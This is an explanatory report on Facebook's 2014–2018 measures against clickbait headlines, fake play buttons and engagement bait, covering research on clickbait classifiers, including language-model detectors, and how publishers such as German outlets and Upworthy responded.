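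The matching can also balance only the characteristics that the researchers recorded, and some of the ratings are odd. Workers rated the New York Times headline "A Superior Chicken Soup" as clickbait, although readers can easily tell from it what they will get. Retweets also varied widely. Articles received 145 on average, with a standard deviation of 527, so a small number did far better than the rest, and some of those could easily have been clickbait. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) cites figures from Buzzsumo, a company that tracks sharing, in which people had shared the top "information gap" headlines on Facebook millions of times before Facebook's 2017 update. A feed that promotes successful posts is most likely to promote these exceptions.

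Other studies suggest that the type of clickbait matters. *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter (X)* found that, across 25,600 tweets, posts with more sensational features received more retweets, which seems to be the opposite of Mukherjee and colleagues' result. But the features it counted, such as slang, hashtags and words in capitals, have little to do with withholding information. According to a summary from UC Davis, exaggerated wording reduced engagement, as did forward referencing, in which a headline points to something in the article without saying what it is.

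Public Health Post describes research that found a similar split between "information bait", which holds back the outcome of a story, and "rage bait", which provokes anger. Information bait consistently did worse than other headlines, but people were nearly three times as likely to share rage bait as headlines that were not clickbait. A ranking that rewarded reactions would therefore have tended to push down information bait, the kind of headline Facebook had complained about, while giving publishers a reason to make people angry.

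Part of the difficulty is that people can react to a post without opening it. A team that included the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar studied public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 and found that about 75% of shares came from people who had not clicked the link first, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. Someone who sees "Council votes to close three of the city's nine libraries" already knows enough to share it or write an angry comment, but "You won't believe what the council just did" gives them little to react to. A low reaction rate may therefore reflect how little the headline revealed rather than what readers thought of the article. Facebook could have avoided this by counting only reactions from people who had clicked. El-Arini and Tang did mention people liking or commenting "when they return to Facebook", but they did not say exactly whose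 reactions the ratio included.

The reaction rate could also penalize good journalism. People may want to read about a massacre or a friend's bereavement but feel unable to click "Like", the only one-click response Facebook offered in 2014. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook later learned, from a group of people it had asked to rate their feeds, that likes, clicks, comments and shares did not always show what mattered to them. Facebook cited serious news and sad news from friends as examples, as part of its case for giving more weight to reading time.

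### Facebook's assessment in 2016

Two years after the update, Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote that it had "helped" but that Pages still relied on clickbait headlines and users still asked for clearly written ones. They gave no figures for the improvement. They said the update reduced the reach of posts that people clicked on and quickly returned from, but did not mention reactions.

One of the remaining headlines they cited was about a dog that barked at a deliveryman, whose "Reaction Was Priceless". Someone who clicked on it might well watch to the end, laugh and share it with friends. The time spent away from Facebook and the reaction rate would then both count in the post's favor, even though the headline withheld what the deliveryman did.

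## 2016 and 2017: Facebook's headline classifiers

On August 4, 2016, Facebook announced that it would also judge links by the wording of their headlines. A headline classifier is a program that estimates from the wording whether a headline is clickbait. Unlike the post-click signals of 2014, it can flag a link before anyone clicks on it and regardless of whether readers enjoy the article. Ingram (2016), in *You’ll Never Guess What Facebook Is Doing to Reduce Clickbait*, counted this as Facebook's fourth or fifth change against clickbait in two years.

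### The August 2016 system

Peysakhovich and Hendrix reported that Facebook first categorized tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait if they withheld necessary information or exaggerated the article. A team reviewed thousands of headlines, and its members checked one another's decisions. Facebook did not explain who labeled the rest or whether anyone read the articles.

Software then compared the clickbait with other headlines to find phrases that were common only in clickbait. This filtered out ordinary phrases that appear in both. In the headline about the fall on the red carpet, "you'll never believe" is a useful clue, but "on the red carpet" also appears in plain entertainment news.

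The software then used these phrases to flag posts, and recorded which Page had posted each link and which web domain it led to. Facebook ranked links lower in the feed if they came from Pages or domains that consistently posted clickbait. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Fox News' *Facebook moves to crack down on 'clickbait' in news feeds* (2016), the links also appeared in fewer people's feeds. Tracking domains as well as Pages made the penalty harder to escape, because a publisher can open a new Page more easily than it can move its website to a new domain.

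Facebook promised to stop demoting a Page's posts once the Page stopped posting clickbait. It did not say how much clickbait a Page had to post to count as posting it "consistently", how large the demotion was or how long recovery took. Publishers therefore could not work out how much clickbait they could post without being demoted.

The classifier gave Facebook a more editorial role. The 2014 signals recorded how readers behaved, whereas Facebook's staff now decided what a headline should reveal. The Christian Science Monitor's *You won't believe what Facebook is doing to clickbait headlines*, drawing on TechCrunch, described this as a step further into editorializing, since Facebook could bury an article before users saw it. Ingram described a choice between acting on what people do and acting on what they say they want, and the classifier did the latter. Facebook offered to share its method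 with other sites, according to the Monitor, but it published no model, list of phrases or error rate.

### An illustration with naive Bayes

Facebook compared its method to an email spam filter. Many spam filters have used naive Bayes, which estimates how likely a message is to be spam from how often its words appear in spam and in other mail. Facebook did not say that it used naive Bayes. The numbers below are invented to show how a phrase can suggest that a headline is clickbait.

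Suppose 5% of headlines are clickbait, and the phrase "what happens next" appears in 8% of clickbait headlines and 0.1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 headlines, 5,000 are clickbait, and 400 of those contain the phrase. Of the other 95,000, 95 contain it. The probability that a headline with the phrase is clickbait is therefore 400 ÷ (400 + 95), or 81%.

The same calculation is easier to extend in odds. Before the filter processes the words, the odds that a headline is clickbait are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The phrase is 80 times as common in clickbait as elsewhere (8% against 0.1%), so the odds become 80 to 19, which is again a probability of 81%.

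If the publisher rewords the headline with a phrase that is only twice as common in clickbait as in other headlines, the odds fall to 2 to 19, or about 10%. The new headline may withhold as much as the old one, but the filter misses this because it uses wording as a proxy for withholding.

Several weak clues together can be strong evidence. If a headline has three phrases that are each four times as common in clickbait, its odds of being clickbait are 64 to 19 (4 × 4 × 4 = 64), or 77%. Multiplying this way assumes that, within clickbait and within other headlines, the presence of one phrase doesn't change the chance of another. That assumption is usually false, which is why the method is called naive.

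A filter that checks only single words also ignores their order. *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina, Sundar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Want to Hear Biden and Harris Plans for Next Year?" and "Biden and Harris Want to Hear Plans for Next Year". Both contain the same words, so such a filter would give them the same score. Looking for whole phrases, as Facebook did, preserves some of the order.

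### The May 2017 changes

On May 17, 2017, Facebook announced three changes to the system in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017). The company would score individual posts as well as Pages and domains, detect headlines that withhold information separately from those that exaggerate, and start testing the method in more languages.

Scoring individual posts let Facebook catch clickbait that the 2016 system missed because it penalized only consistent offenders. A publisher that used clickbait occasionally could stay below the limit, and a new Page had no record to judge. The 2016 system also demoted a penalized Page's informative headlines along with its clickbait.

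The two penalties, both of which Facebook kept, also give publishers different incentives. Suppose a publisher posts ten links a day, and each brings 1,000 visits with a plain headline or 2,000 with clickbait. Turning three of the ten into clickbait raises the daily total from 10,000 visits to 13,000. If Facebook then halves the traffic to those three posts, the total returns to 10,000 and the publisher gains nothing. If it halves the traffic to the whole Page, the total falls to 6,500, less than plain headlines would have brought. A Page penalty therefore deters clickbait more strongly, but it works only on publishers that Facebook catches often enough.

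A Page's record can also help in judging a single post. In the naive Bayes example, a phrase twice as common in clickbait as in other headlines raised the probability of clickbait to only about 10%. If half of a Page's past headlines were clickbait, the odds that its next headline was clickbait would start at 1 to 1 instead of 1 to 19, and the same phrase would raise them to 2 to 1, or 67%. Facebook did not describe how it combined the two kinds of evidence.

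Babu and colleagues reported that Facebook had learned from the 2016 update that it could detect withholding and exaggeration better separately, but they did not explain why. Separating them made sense because the two use different language. The withholding headline "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS…" has little in common with Facebook's new example of exaggeration, which called ginger tea "the secret to everlasting youth".

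A naive Bayes example suggests one reason. Suppose 5% of headlines are clickbait, and half of those withhold information while the other half exaggerate. Two phrases each appear in 16% of withholding headlines, 2% of ordinary headlines and no exaggerating ones. A classifier with a single clickbait category would find each phrase in 8% of clickbait, four times the ordinary rate, and would give a headline containing both a 46% probability of being clickbait. A classifier for withholding alone would start from a lower share, 2.5% of headlines, but each phrase would be about eight times as common in that group as elsewhere, so it would give the same headline a 63% probability of withholding information. The single-category classifier underestimates how often the phrases occur together in clickbait because it averages in exaggerating headlines, which contain neither.

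Facebook also labeled more headlines, reaching hundreds of thousands by 2017. More examples make it easier to detect rarer clickbait phrases. If a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 clickbait headlines, a collection of 2,000 clickbait headlines will contain it about twice, which could easily be chance, while a collection of 20,000 will contain it about 20 times. The growth since 2016 may be smaller than it sounds, because the 2017 figure included headlines that weren't clickbait, and the 2016 figure could be a count of clickbait alone.

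Facebook had to add languages because a list of English phrases, unlike the 2014 signals, is useless for headlines in Hindi. According to later notes on the same announcement, Facebook extended the demotions in July 2018 to languages including Romanian, Turkish, Russian, Bulgarian, Dutch, Greek, Hungarian and Hindi, and in December 2018 to Indonesian and Bengali. For almost two years after the first classifier, a publisher in Hindi could therefore use phrases that would have counted against it in English.

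In 2017 Facebook also acted against problems that headline wording cannot reveal. A week before the May announcement, it began to make links to low-quality websites less visible (Ingram, 2017, *Facebook Tweaks News Feed to Crack Down on ‘Low Quality’ Sites*). At the end of June it moved to limit the reach of people who frequently posted large numbers of clickbait links (Fortune, 2017, *Facebook Is Changing Its News Feed Algorithm Again*). In August it acted against posts with fake play buttons (Huddleston, 2017, *Facebook Declares War on Video Clickbait*). A headline classifier cannot detect these buttons because they lure people into clicking without using any words.

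### Classifiers that researchers published

Facebook did not report its classifier's accuracy, so the best evidence on how well wording identifies clickbait comes from academic research of the same period.

In *Stop Clickbait* (2016), Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues trained a classifier on 15,000 headlines, half of them clickbait. They took the clickbait from BuzzFeed, Upworthy, ViralNova and two similar sites, and the other half from Wikinews, a news site written by volunteers. The classifier used 14 features, including headline length, unusual punctuation, internet slang and common word sequences. It labeled 93% of the headlines correctly, compared with 76% for Downworthy, a browser tool that uses a fixed list of phrases. Of the headlines the classifier flagged, 95% were clickbait (its precision), and it flagged 90% of all the clickbait (its recall).

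Contractions such as "they're" and "you'll" were among the strongest clues, even though they don't hide information. They appeared in nearly 22% of clickbait headlines and only 0.6% of the others. If 5% of headlines were clickbait, a naive Bayes filter using only those rates would give a headline with a contraction about a 66% chance of being clickbait. Clickbait headlines were also longer, averaging 10 words compared with 7.

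These differences partly reflect where the headlines came from. Wikinews has a style guide for headlines, and its contributors check each article before publication. A classifier could therefore score well by learning to tell Wikinews from BuzzFeed, without learning much about clickbait at an ordinary newspaper.

The Clickbait Challenge, a 2017 research competition, was a harder test because all its material came from the publishers' own tweets. *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast and Hagen, 2018) describes a collection of 38,517 tweets that 27 large news publishers, from the BBC to BuzzFeed, posted between December 2016 and April 2017. Five paid workers rated each tweet for clickbait on a four-point scale, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' study of retweets. The organizers gave competitors about half of the tweets for training and kept the rest secret for the test. One hundred teams registered,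 and 13 submitted working detectors.

The winner, a neural network by Yiwei Zhou that used only the tweet's text, had an accuracy of 85.6%. Only about 24% of the test tweets were clickbait, so another entry that flagged almost nothing still had an accuracy of 76.4%. The winner's precision was 72% and its recall 65%, so more than a quarter of the tweets it flagged were not clickbait, and it missed over a third of the clickbait. Potthast and Hagen urged caution about the much higher scores in some earlier research because the datasets were flawed.

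Several other entries also used the text of the linked article, but none beat Zhou's. This doesn't show that the article is irrelevant, because the workers had rated how strongly each tweet baited readers, and a detector can often predict such a rating from the tweet alone.

### Wrongly flagged headlines

A classifier's precision depends on how common clickbait is among the headlines it checks. Half of the headlines in Chakraborty and colleagues' test were clickbait. With a recall of 90%, their classifier would flag 4,500 of the 5,000 clickbait headlines in a feed of 100,000 where 5% are clickbait. It wrongly flagged about 4.7% of the other headlines in the test, and at that rate it would also flag about 4,500 of the feed's 95,000 other headlines. About half of its flags would then be wrong.

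The researchers' field test shows this pattern. In April 2016, 37 people used the classifier as a browser extension and reported its mistakes. Its precision was 100% on BuzzFeed and 83% on the New York Times, where clickbait was presumably rarer. The true figures may be lower, since people do not report every mistake they see.

Judging whole Pages, as Facebook did in 2016, makes such mistakes less harmful. At the same error rates, a Page with 100 honest headlines would get about five wrong flags, while one with 100 clickbait headlines would get about 90 flags. A rule that demoted only Pages with more than 30 flags would rarely demote the first or miss the second. Scoring posts individually removes this protection. Facebook could reduce wrong flags by requiring a higher probability before acting, but it would then miss more clickbait.

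Averaging over a Page works poorly when the classifier keeps making the same mistake. A satirical site that often imitates clickbait would collect many wrong flags and look like a consistent offender. A Bloomberg opinion column in Dawn (2016) predicted that Facebook's classifier would probably flag sarcastic headlines about Facebook in the New York Times and the Guardian, because they contained "shocker" and "you won't believe". The columnist was guessing, without access to the classifier, but matching phrases would produce this kind of error.

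Later research found similar mistakes. Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025) tested several language models on Croatian headlines in *What Makes You CLIC*. The models repeatedly flagged "Sensation: Niko Kovač the new coach of Bayern" (translated) as clickbait, although it gives the whole story, and also flagged "Iraq: Five American soldiers killed in 24 hours". Dramatic words, numbers and capital letters are common in clickbait, but they also appear in headlines about dramatic events.

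The models also missed clickbait written in a neutral tone. For example, they passed "He didn't need an editor. He knew everything about writing", which never identifies the man. A publisher could write many headlines like this one to avoid a phrase-based classifier.

### Disagreement among labelers

Classifiers learn from human labels, and people often disagree about what clickbait is. Researchers measure agreement between labelers with kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In the Clickbait Challenge, kappa was only 0.21 on the four-point scale, and 0.36 after the organizers merged the scale into two categories. Potthast and Hagen argued that clickbait is a matter of degree, since every post with a link tries to attract clicks and readers differ over when this becomes excessive. They therefore asked competitors to predict how strong the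 clickbait was instead of giving a yes or no.

Anđelić and colleagues had five volunteers judge each of 2,907 headlines without seeing the articles, and measured their agreement at a kappa of 0.53. Chakraborty and colleagues got 0.79, but their volunteers labeled only headlines from sites known for clickbait. The researchers assumed that no Wikinews headline was clickbait, so nobody had to judge the borderline headlines that an ordinary newspaper would have included.

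Accuracy also seems to depend on agreement. The next table compares each study's best detector with the strategy of always guessing the more common label. The last column gives the share of that strategy's errors that the detector avoided.

| Study | Agreement between labelers (kappa) | Accuracy of always guessing the more common label | Accuracy of the best detector | Share of errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
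| Chakraborty and colleagues | 0.79 | 50% | 93% | 86% |
| Anđelić and colleagues | 0.53 | 55% | 78% | 51% |
| Potthast and Hagen | 0.36 | 76% | 86% | About 40% |

Three studies with different languages and methods cannot establish a rule. But the order is what one would expect, because a detector cannot reliably predict labels that another group of people would have assigned differently.

Facebook's reviewers checked one another's work, which probably made their labels more consistent, but users might still have disagreed with those labels. Chakraborty and colleagues asked 12 regular news readers which of 200 clickbait headlines they would like to block. On average, only 15% of the headlines picked by either of two readers were picked by both. A single blocking rule would have blocked many headlines that some of these readers were happy to see.

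Researchers also build different assumptions into their detectors. Molina and colleagues ran four detectors, each fairly accurate on its own test data, on the same 371 headlines. All four agreed on only 47% of them. Two had been trained on headlines labeled by people, and the other two on headlines labeled by publisher, on the assumption that a publisher such as BuzzFeed always writes clickbait and one such as the Wall Street Journal never does. The two trained on human labels agreed 78% of the time, more than any other pair. Many of the headlines contained typical clickbait features such as questions, lists and superlatives, so they were probably harder to classify than a random sample of news.

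### Detection with language models

By 2025, researchers could ask a general language model whether a headline was clickbait without first training it on labeled headlines. The results were decent, but smaller programs trained for the task usually did better.

In the Croatian study, the best detector was BERTić, a small model for South Slavic languages that Anđelić and colleagues trained on their labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78. GPT-4.1, a much larger general model from OpenAI, scored at most 0.68, with an English prompt that included examples. It scored only 0.30 when the prompt gave a definition of clickbait and a list of its typical features but no examples. Spelling out the definition lowered the score, perhaps because the volunteers had not applied it in the same way.

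*Click it or Leave it* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in English. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, had an F1 score of 0.71 with instructions alone and 0.82 with a few examples. Google's Gemini-3 Flash reached 0.84 with examples. The paper's own detector scored 0.91 by combining a numerical representation of each headline's meaning with 15 simple features, such as superlatives, numbers and the word "you". It scored 0.86 without those features. Some of the headlines came from BuzzFeed, Upworthy and ViralNova, so this detector too may partly have learned the style of particular publishers.

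Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Acting Flatterers via LLMs Sycophancy*, used a language model indirectly. They prompted GPT-4o to write one argument in a headline's favor and another against it, taking advantage of language models' tendency to support whatever position a prompt suggests. A smaller model then read the headline and both arguments before classifying it. They tested the method on three collections of English headlines:

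| Method | DL-Clickbait | CD-Clickbait | NC-Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 83.4% | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 89.1% | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Smaller model with both arguments | 94.5% | 87.5% | 73.8% |

Accuracy depended more on the headlines tested than on the method used. The new method was 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate than plain GPT-4o, but its accuracy fell by more than 20 points from the easiest collection of headlines to the hardest. Half of the headlines in NC-Clickbait's test were clickbait, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform on a real feed.

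These studies used older, weaker models, so their results probably understate what language models can do now. But some of a detector's apparent errors come from labelers disagreeing about the right answer, which better models would not change.

In *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution*, Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025) rewrote real news headlines using a list of clickbait tactics, including curiosity gaps and exaggeration, and trained a model to identify which tactics each headline used. This extends the distinction Facebook made in 2017. A publisher who learns that a headline withholds information knows what to fix, which would not be clear from a clickbait score alone. The method may do less well on real clickbait, since publishers do not write their headlines from the researchers' list.

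### Judging exaggeration without the article

Withholding is often clear from the headline alone. The couch-cushion headline, for example, leaves out what she saw. Exaggeration is harder to detect because it depends on the facts. An invented headline such as "New drug halves deaths from heart failure" could be a fair report of a large trial or a wild claim based on a study of mice.

Facebook labeled headlines by whether they exaggerated the article, but its software looked for phrases in the headline. Such software can recognize wording that often accompanies exaggeration, such as "WOW!" or "You've GOT to see this!", but it will miss a false claim in sober language and may flag a true one in excited language. To detect that the apples headline was misleading, a classifier would need information about apples or the text of the article.

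Quartz's *Facebook can't kill clickbait* made a broader version of this criticism after the 2016 announcement, arguing that people must read a piece to decide whether it is clickbait. It defined clickbait as writing whose only purpose is to show readers advertisements. Facebook's definition concerns the headline, so the criticism applies better to exaggeration than to withholding. But withholding can also depend on more than the headline. Potthast and Hagen show a tweet whose picture supplies the detail its text leaves out.

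In a November 2026 experiment, Zhou and Zhang measured how much a headline's wording affects language models with and without the article. For *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), they wrote five versions of a headline for each of 60 real and invented events, and asked four Chinese models to rate how serious each event was on a five-point scale. Emotional wording combined with an approximate number raised ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with a neutral headline about the same event. When the models also received the article, this effect shrank by 54% to 80%, depending on the model, but never disappeared. They did not calculate confidence intervals, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

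The models could still detect manipulation to some extent. Zhou and Zhang also gave them 29 pairs of real headlines, each with one neutral and one manipulative headline, and each model, on average, rated the manipulative ones as more misleading. But the manipulative headlines also led the models to rate the events as more serious. A model that sees only a headline can therefore detect exaggeration but can't tell how large it is.

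Some newer tools therefore use the article as well. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) describes a system that compares what a reader would conclude from a headline and picture with what the full article supports. It then assesses whether a new headline could correct the misleading impression or whether the picture is the main problem. *ClickGuard* (Michaluk, Kubita and Urban, 2026) presents a browser extension that summarizes the article in one or two sentences, so readers can find out what a headline withheld without reading to the end. The extension can also warn readers about a suspicious headline before they open the article, but it shows a percentage score for how likely the article is to be clickbait only after they open it, when the publisher already has the click.

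## 2014 to 2018: How publishers responded

A publisher whose headlines lost reach could write more informative ones, seek the same traffic on another platform or with a tactic the new rule did not cover, or close. Facebook did not publish figures on how many publishers took each course, so the evidence comes from outside researchers and publishers' own accounts.

### German news outlets on Facebook

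A 2021 study by Juliane Lischka and Marcel Garz in *New Media & Society* covers both the 2014 and the 2016 updates. The Media Management and Transformation Centre (2021), to which Garz belonged, wrote that publishers faced a dilemma over how much clickbait they could use to attract readers without annoying them.

Lischka and Garz collected all 856,252 posts that 37 German outlets published on their Facebook Pages between January 2013 and June 2017, along with 1.3 million tweets. Ten of the outlets were national and 27 regional, and all had started in print. Freelancers labeled 20,000 of the posts and 20,000 of the tweets, counting both withholding information and exaggeration as clickbait. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels to estimate the probability that each message was clickbait, then averaged the probabilities for each outlet and month, so 6% means that roughly six posts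 in 100 were clickbait.

Most outlets used little clickbait. The average was 5.9% on Facebook and 2.8% on Twitter, although individual outlets on Facebook ranged from 2% at Freie Presse, a regional newspaper, to 28% at Focus, a news magazine. The Facebook average rose from about 5% in 2013 to about 7% by late 2016, then leveled off or fell.

Lischka and Garz tested Facebook's two updates by comparing the trend in outlets' clickbait use before August 2014 with the trends between the updates and after the second. The 2014 update, based on what readers did after clicking, made no detectable difference. The trend turned downward after the 2016 classifier, a change statistically significant at the 1% level, but outlets still used more clickbait than they had between January 2013 and July 2014.

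Outlets appear to have complied partly with the classifier and not at all with the post-click signals. Lischka and Garz suggest that the 2014 signals may not have identified clickbait well enough for outlets to notice a loss of reach.

That explanation is doubtful because the 2016 classifier may not have worked in German. The 2014 signals worked in any language, but the 2016 classifier relied on phrases, and Facebook did not announce tests in more languages until May 2017, a month before the German data end. If the first classifier contained only English phrases, it would have caught almost no German headlines. In that case, the outlets changed course after the 2016 update even though it barely affected them, having ignored the 2014 update that did apply to them. They may have reacted to the 2016 announcement before any penalty, or the decline may have had another cause.

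The study can't settle this because it has no untreated control group. Facebook changed the ranking for all 37 outlets at once, so the only comparison is between earlier and later months. Anything else that changed in late 2016, including the argument over fake news after the American election, could look like an effect of the classifier. Twitter is not a clean comparison either, because it was moving from a chronological feed to a ranked one in 2015 and 2016. Clickbait on Twitter did not increase when it introduced ranking, which is evidence against the view that any ranked feed produces more clickbait.

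Lischka and Garz also classified the text of the posts, whereas Facebook's classifier judged the headlines of the links. An outlet could have removed clickbait from one but not the other.

### What readers rewarded

Facebook's penalties were only one influence on editors. Lischka and Garz found that likes and shares on Facebook rose with an outlet's use of clickbait until its clickbait probability reached 21%, then fell. On Twitter, the peak came at a probability of 6%.

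The average German outlet used far less clickbait than the 21% at which Facebook likes and shares peaked, so more clickbait would apparently have brought it more of both. The outlets had used even less before Facebook acted, so fear of demotion is not needed to explain their restraint. They were newspapers with reputations to protect, and they depended relatively little on Facebook for revenue. The exact peak is uncertain, because 21% is more than three standard deviations above the average and few outlets came near it.

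Other research suggests that stock phrases did little to increase engagement. Scimex's *How Facebook clickbaits you into engaging will shock you!* summarizes a study of 4,000 Facebook posts, in which posts with phrases such as "this will blow your mind" got about a quarter fewer reactions, shares and comments. Posts with unusual punctuation in the headline got up to 2.5 times more. These are correlations, and neither study had data on clicks, which bring publishers advertising revenue.

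Editors responded only weakly to readers. In Lischka and Garz's model, an extra 100,000 likes and shares for clickbait raised its use by 1.4 percentage points the following month. The average was only 4,712 likes and shares a month, so doubling it would raise the use of clickbait by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Outlets also converged in how much clickbait they used. Those above the median in one month tended to use less the next month, and those below it tended to use more. Lischka and Garz think editors watched their rivals and adjusted to them without any agreement. Some of this may be chance, because an outlet tends to return to its normal level after an unusually clickbait-heavy month, whatever its rivals do. The convergence weakened after both of Facebook's updates, so publishers seem to have reacted differently from one another.

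### Publishers outside the German sample

Facebook's main problem was with publishers other than established newspapers. In *The reach of commercially motivated junk news on Facebook*, Burger, Kanhai and colleagues (2019) compared 20 Pages of mainstream Dutch media with 63 Pages that published junk news, which they defined as cheaply made stories, often copied from other sites and posted under clickbait headlines to earn advertising revenue.

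Between 2013 and 2017, the junk news and mainstream groups each published about 58,000 or 59,000 posts. The median junk post received 70 reactions and 13 shares, compared with 42 reactions and 5 shares for the median mainstream post. Interactions with junk news also grew faster, and from the start of 2016 the average junk post consistently received more interactions than the average mainstream post.

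Facebook did not extend its clickbait demotions to Dutch until July 2018, so the growth is not evidence that these publishers defied the headline classifier. Until then, the 2014 signals applied, and a post with many likes and shares could do well on them. Burger and colleagues also built their list from sites active in 2017. Sites that had already failed were less likely to be on it, which makes junk news look more successful than it was.

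How much clickbait a study finds depends heavily on its classifier. In *Diving Deep into Clickbaits*, Rony, Hassan and Yousuf (2017) examined 1.67 million Facebook posts by 153 American media organizations from 2014 to 2016. They classed 24% of posts from large newspapers as clickbait, about four times the German average. The figure was 48% for broadcasters, slightly more than the 46% for websites that two other sources had listed as clickbait publishers.

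Lifestyle, sports and entertainment channels account for most of the broadcasters' total. Their clickbait rate was 62%, compared with 22% for news broadcasters. The classifier found more clickbait on home-improvement channels than on clickbait sites, so it is probably detecting a chatty style as well as withheld information. The difference between the American and German levels is therefore weak evidence about the publishers, and a change over time within one study is more informative.

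### Upworthy's change of strategy

Upworthy changed its headlines more than a year before Facebook introduced the classifier. In March 2015 its co-founder, Peter Koechley, apologized for having "unleashed a monster", according to Nieman Lab's *A year into its new original content strategy* (2016). That month its new editorial director, Amy O'Leary, "clamped down on clickbait", according to AdExchanger's *Upworthy's Original Content Pays Off*. O'Leary had come from the New York Times to move the site from repackaging other people's videos to producing original articles and videos.

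Ingram (2015), in *Upworthy pivoted, and you'll never guess what happened next*, reported that Upworthy had dropped the job title "curator", let some of its writers go and hired about five new ones. O'Leary also began to check headlines against the stories. In KPBS's *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever* (2017), the NPR report on the site's decline, she said that when a headline promised a story would make readers cry, she would ask the writer whether they had cried while working on it. That question checks for exaggeration but not for withheld information.

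Upworthy still used some teasing headlines eight months into the new strategy. Digiday's *Upworthy's original content push is starting to show results* cited one of the site's most-viewed stories, whose headline invited people to "see what researchers found" when they tested Fiji bottled water against tap water.

It is unclear how much of the change was a response to Facebook. Ingram wrote that Upworthy had stopped using its famous headlines once ViralNova and other imitators flooded social media with them. O'Leary told him she didn't know whether one change at Facebook explained the site's traffic. Both accounts suit a company that doesn't want to seem forced into better behavior, but overuse by imitators would have been a good reason to drop the style even without a penalty.

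The new strategy did not restore Upworthy's audience. comScore counted nearly 29 million monthly visitors in the summer of 2014 and 13.3 million in May 2015, according to Digiday's *Upworthy goes clickbait-free*. The number rose to 16.5 million that September, then fell to 8.5 million in February 2016.

Over the same period, Upworthy's monthly video views rose from 5 million to 256 million, almost all of them on Facebook. Nieman Lab attributed the industry's rush into video to higher advertising rates and Facebook's decision to give video more prominence in the feed. In January 2016, Upworthy laid off 16 of its 97 employees to put more resources into video. The company was complying with Facebook's changes, but it was also replacing one source of reach on Facebook with another. People could now watch its videos without leaving the feed, so Upworthy depended on Facebook more than before.

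### Fake play buttons and still images

Some publishers took advantage of the demand for video without making any. They drew a play button on a link's preview image, so that people who clicked expecting a video were sent to a website, or they uploaded a still image as a video file. Huddleston explained that spammers did this because Facebook's ranking heavily promoted video.

*Taking Action Against Video Clickbait* (Hamodi, Bokhari and Zhang, 2017) announced on August 17, 2017 that Facebook would demote both. Axios' *Facebook cracks down on spammy videos* (2017) reported that the company had trained software to recognize such posts with a technique it called "motion scoring". Facebook did not explain the technique, but the name suggests that it measured how much the picture moved. Facebook also chose not to notify the publishers it demoted, because a notice would have helped them evade the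 rule. As a result, a publisher who had broken the rule by mistake would not learn what to fix.

The timing of these tricks does not establish that publishers switched to them from clickbait headlines to evade the classifier. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Downranks Video Clickbait and Fake Play Buttons*, reported that Facebook had already prohibited fake play buttons in advertisements for "a few years", so the trick was probably older than the 2016 classifier. Publishers could also combine fake play buttons with clickbait headlines. As long as the feed favored real videos, they had a reason to use fake ones, however it treated clickbait headlines.

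Some large publishers used play buttons too. Digiday's *ESPN hacks Facebook links to look like native video* counted 21 video links on the sports broadcaster's Facebook Page over three days one November. Sixteen had a play button that took people to ESPN's own site, where ESPN could earn more from them. The headlines began with "WATCH", so people presumably found a video, but on ESPN's site instead of on Facebook, where they expected it.

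Maia McCann, editor-in-chief of LittleThings, a publisher of inspirational stories and videos, told Digiday that most publishers had stopped using such buttons after Facebook acted against misleading posts. If she was right, most publishers complied, but this is one editor's impression.

### Engagement bait

Engagement bait is a post that asks outright for likes, shares, votes or comments to gain reach. It doesn't need a link or headline. *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) gave the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" and announced that Facebook would start demoting such posts that week.

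Facebook's ranking had made the tactic worthwhile, because it rewarded likes, comments and shares, and asking for them was easier than publishing something that earned them. Staffordshire University's *Facebook, Engagement Baiting, And What Not To Do* (2018) lists the five forms that Facebook named:

| Form | What the post asks people to do |
|---|---|
| Vote bait | Vote by choosing one of Facebook's reaction buttons |
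| React bait | React to the post to express how they feel |
| Share bait | Share the post or Page with friends |
| Tag bait | Tag friends in the post |
| Comment bait | Reply with a particular word, phrase or number |

Much as it had with headlines, Facebook had staff categorize hundreds of thousands of posts, then used them to train software to recognize each form of engagement bait. It immediately demoted individual posts and planned stricter demotions for Pages that repeatedly used engagement bait. Silverman and Huang said Facebook would introduce the Page penalty over several weeks "to give publishers time to adapt". In August, by contrast, it had kept publishers of fake videos uninformed. The difference makes sense if Facebook saw engagement bait as a bad habit of ordinary publishers and fake videos as the work of spammers.

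The rule needed exceptions because many honest posts also ask for a response. Facebook said it would not penalize posts about a missing child, appeals for money or requests for travel tips. Wording alone can't always separate these from bait, since "Share this with everyone you know" could come from a worried parent or from a Page trying to increase its reach.

The rule covered only English at first, and Facebook added more than 20 languages during 2018. In November 2018 it began to demote comments that contained engagement bait, and in January 2019 it began to demote videos with spoken requests for engagement. Publishers may have moved their requests to places the software did not check, although Facebook did not say so.

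### How the demotion affected news sites

In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) estimated how the December 2017 demotion changed the number of visitors Facebook sent to 136 news sites. They used comScore browsing data from more than 2 million people in the United States, with visits from Twitter as a control because Twitter had not changed its ranking in those months.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose Facebook sends a site 1,000 visitors a day before the change and 900 after it, while Twitter sends 100 before and 105 after. Facebook traffic falls to 0.90 of its earlier level, and Twitter traffic rises to 1.05. If Facebook traffic would also have risen to 1.05 without the demotion, then it is at 0.90 ÷ 1.05 = 0.86 of what it would have been, so the demotion reduced it by 14%.

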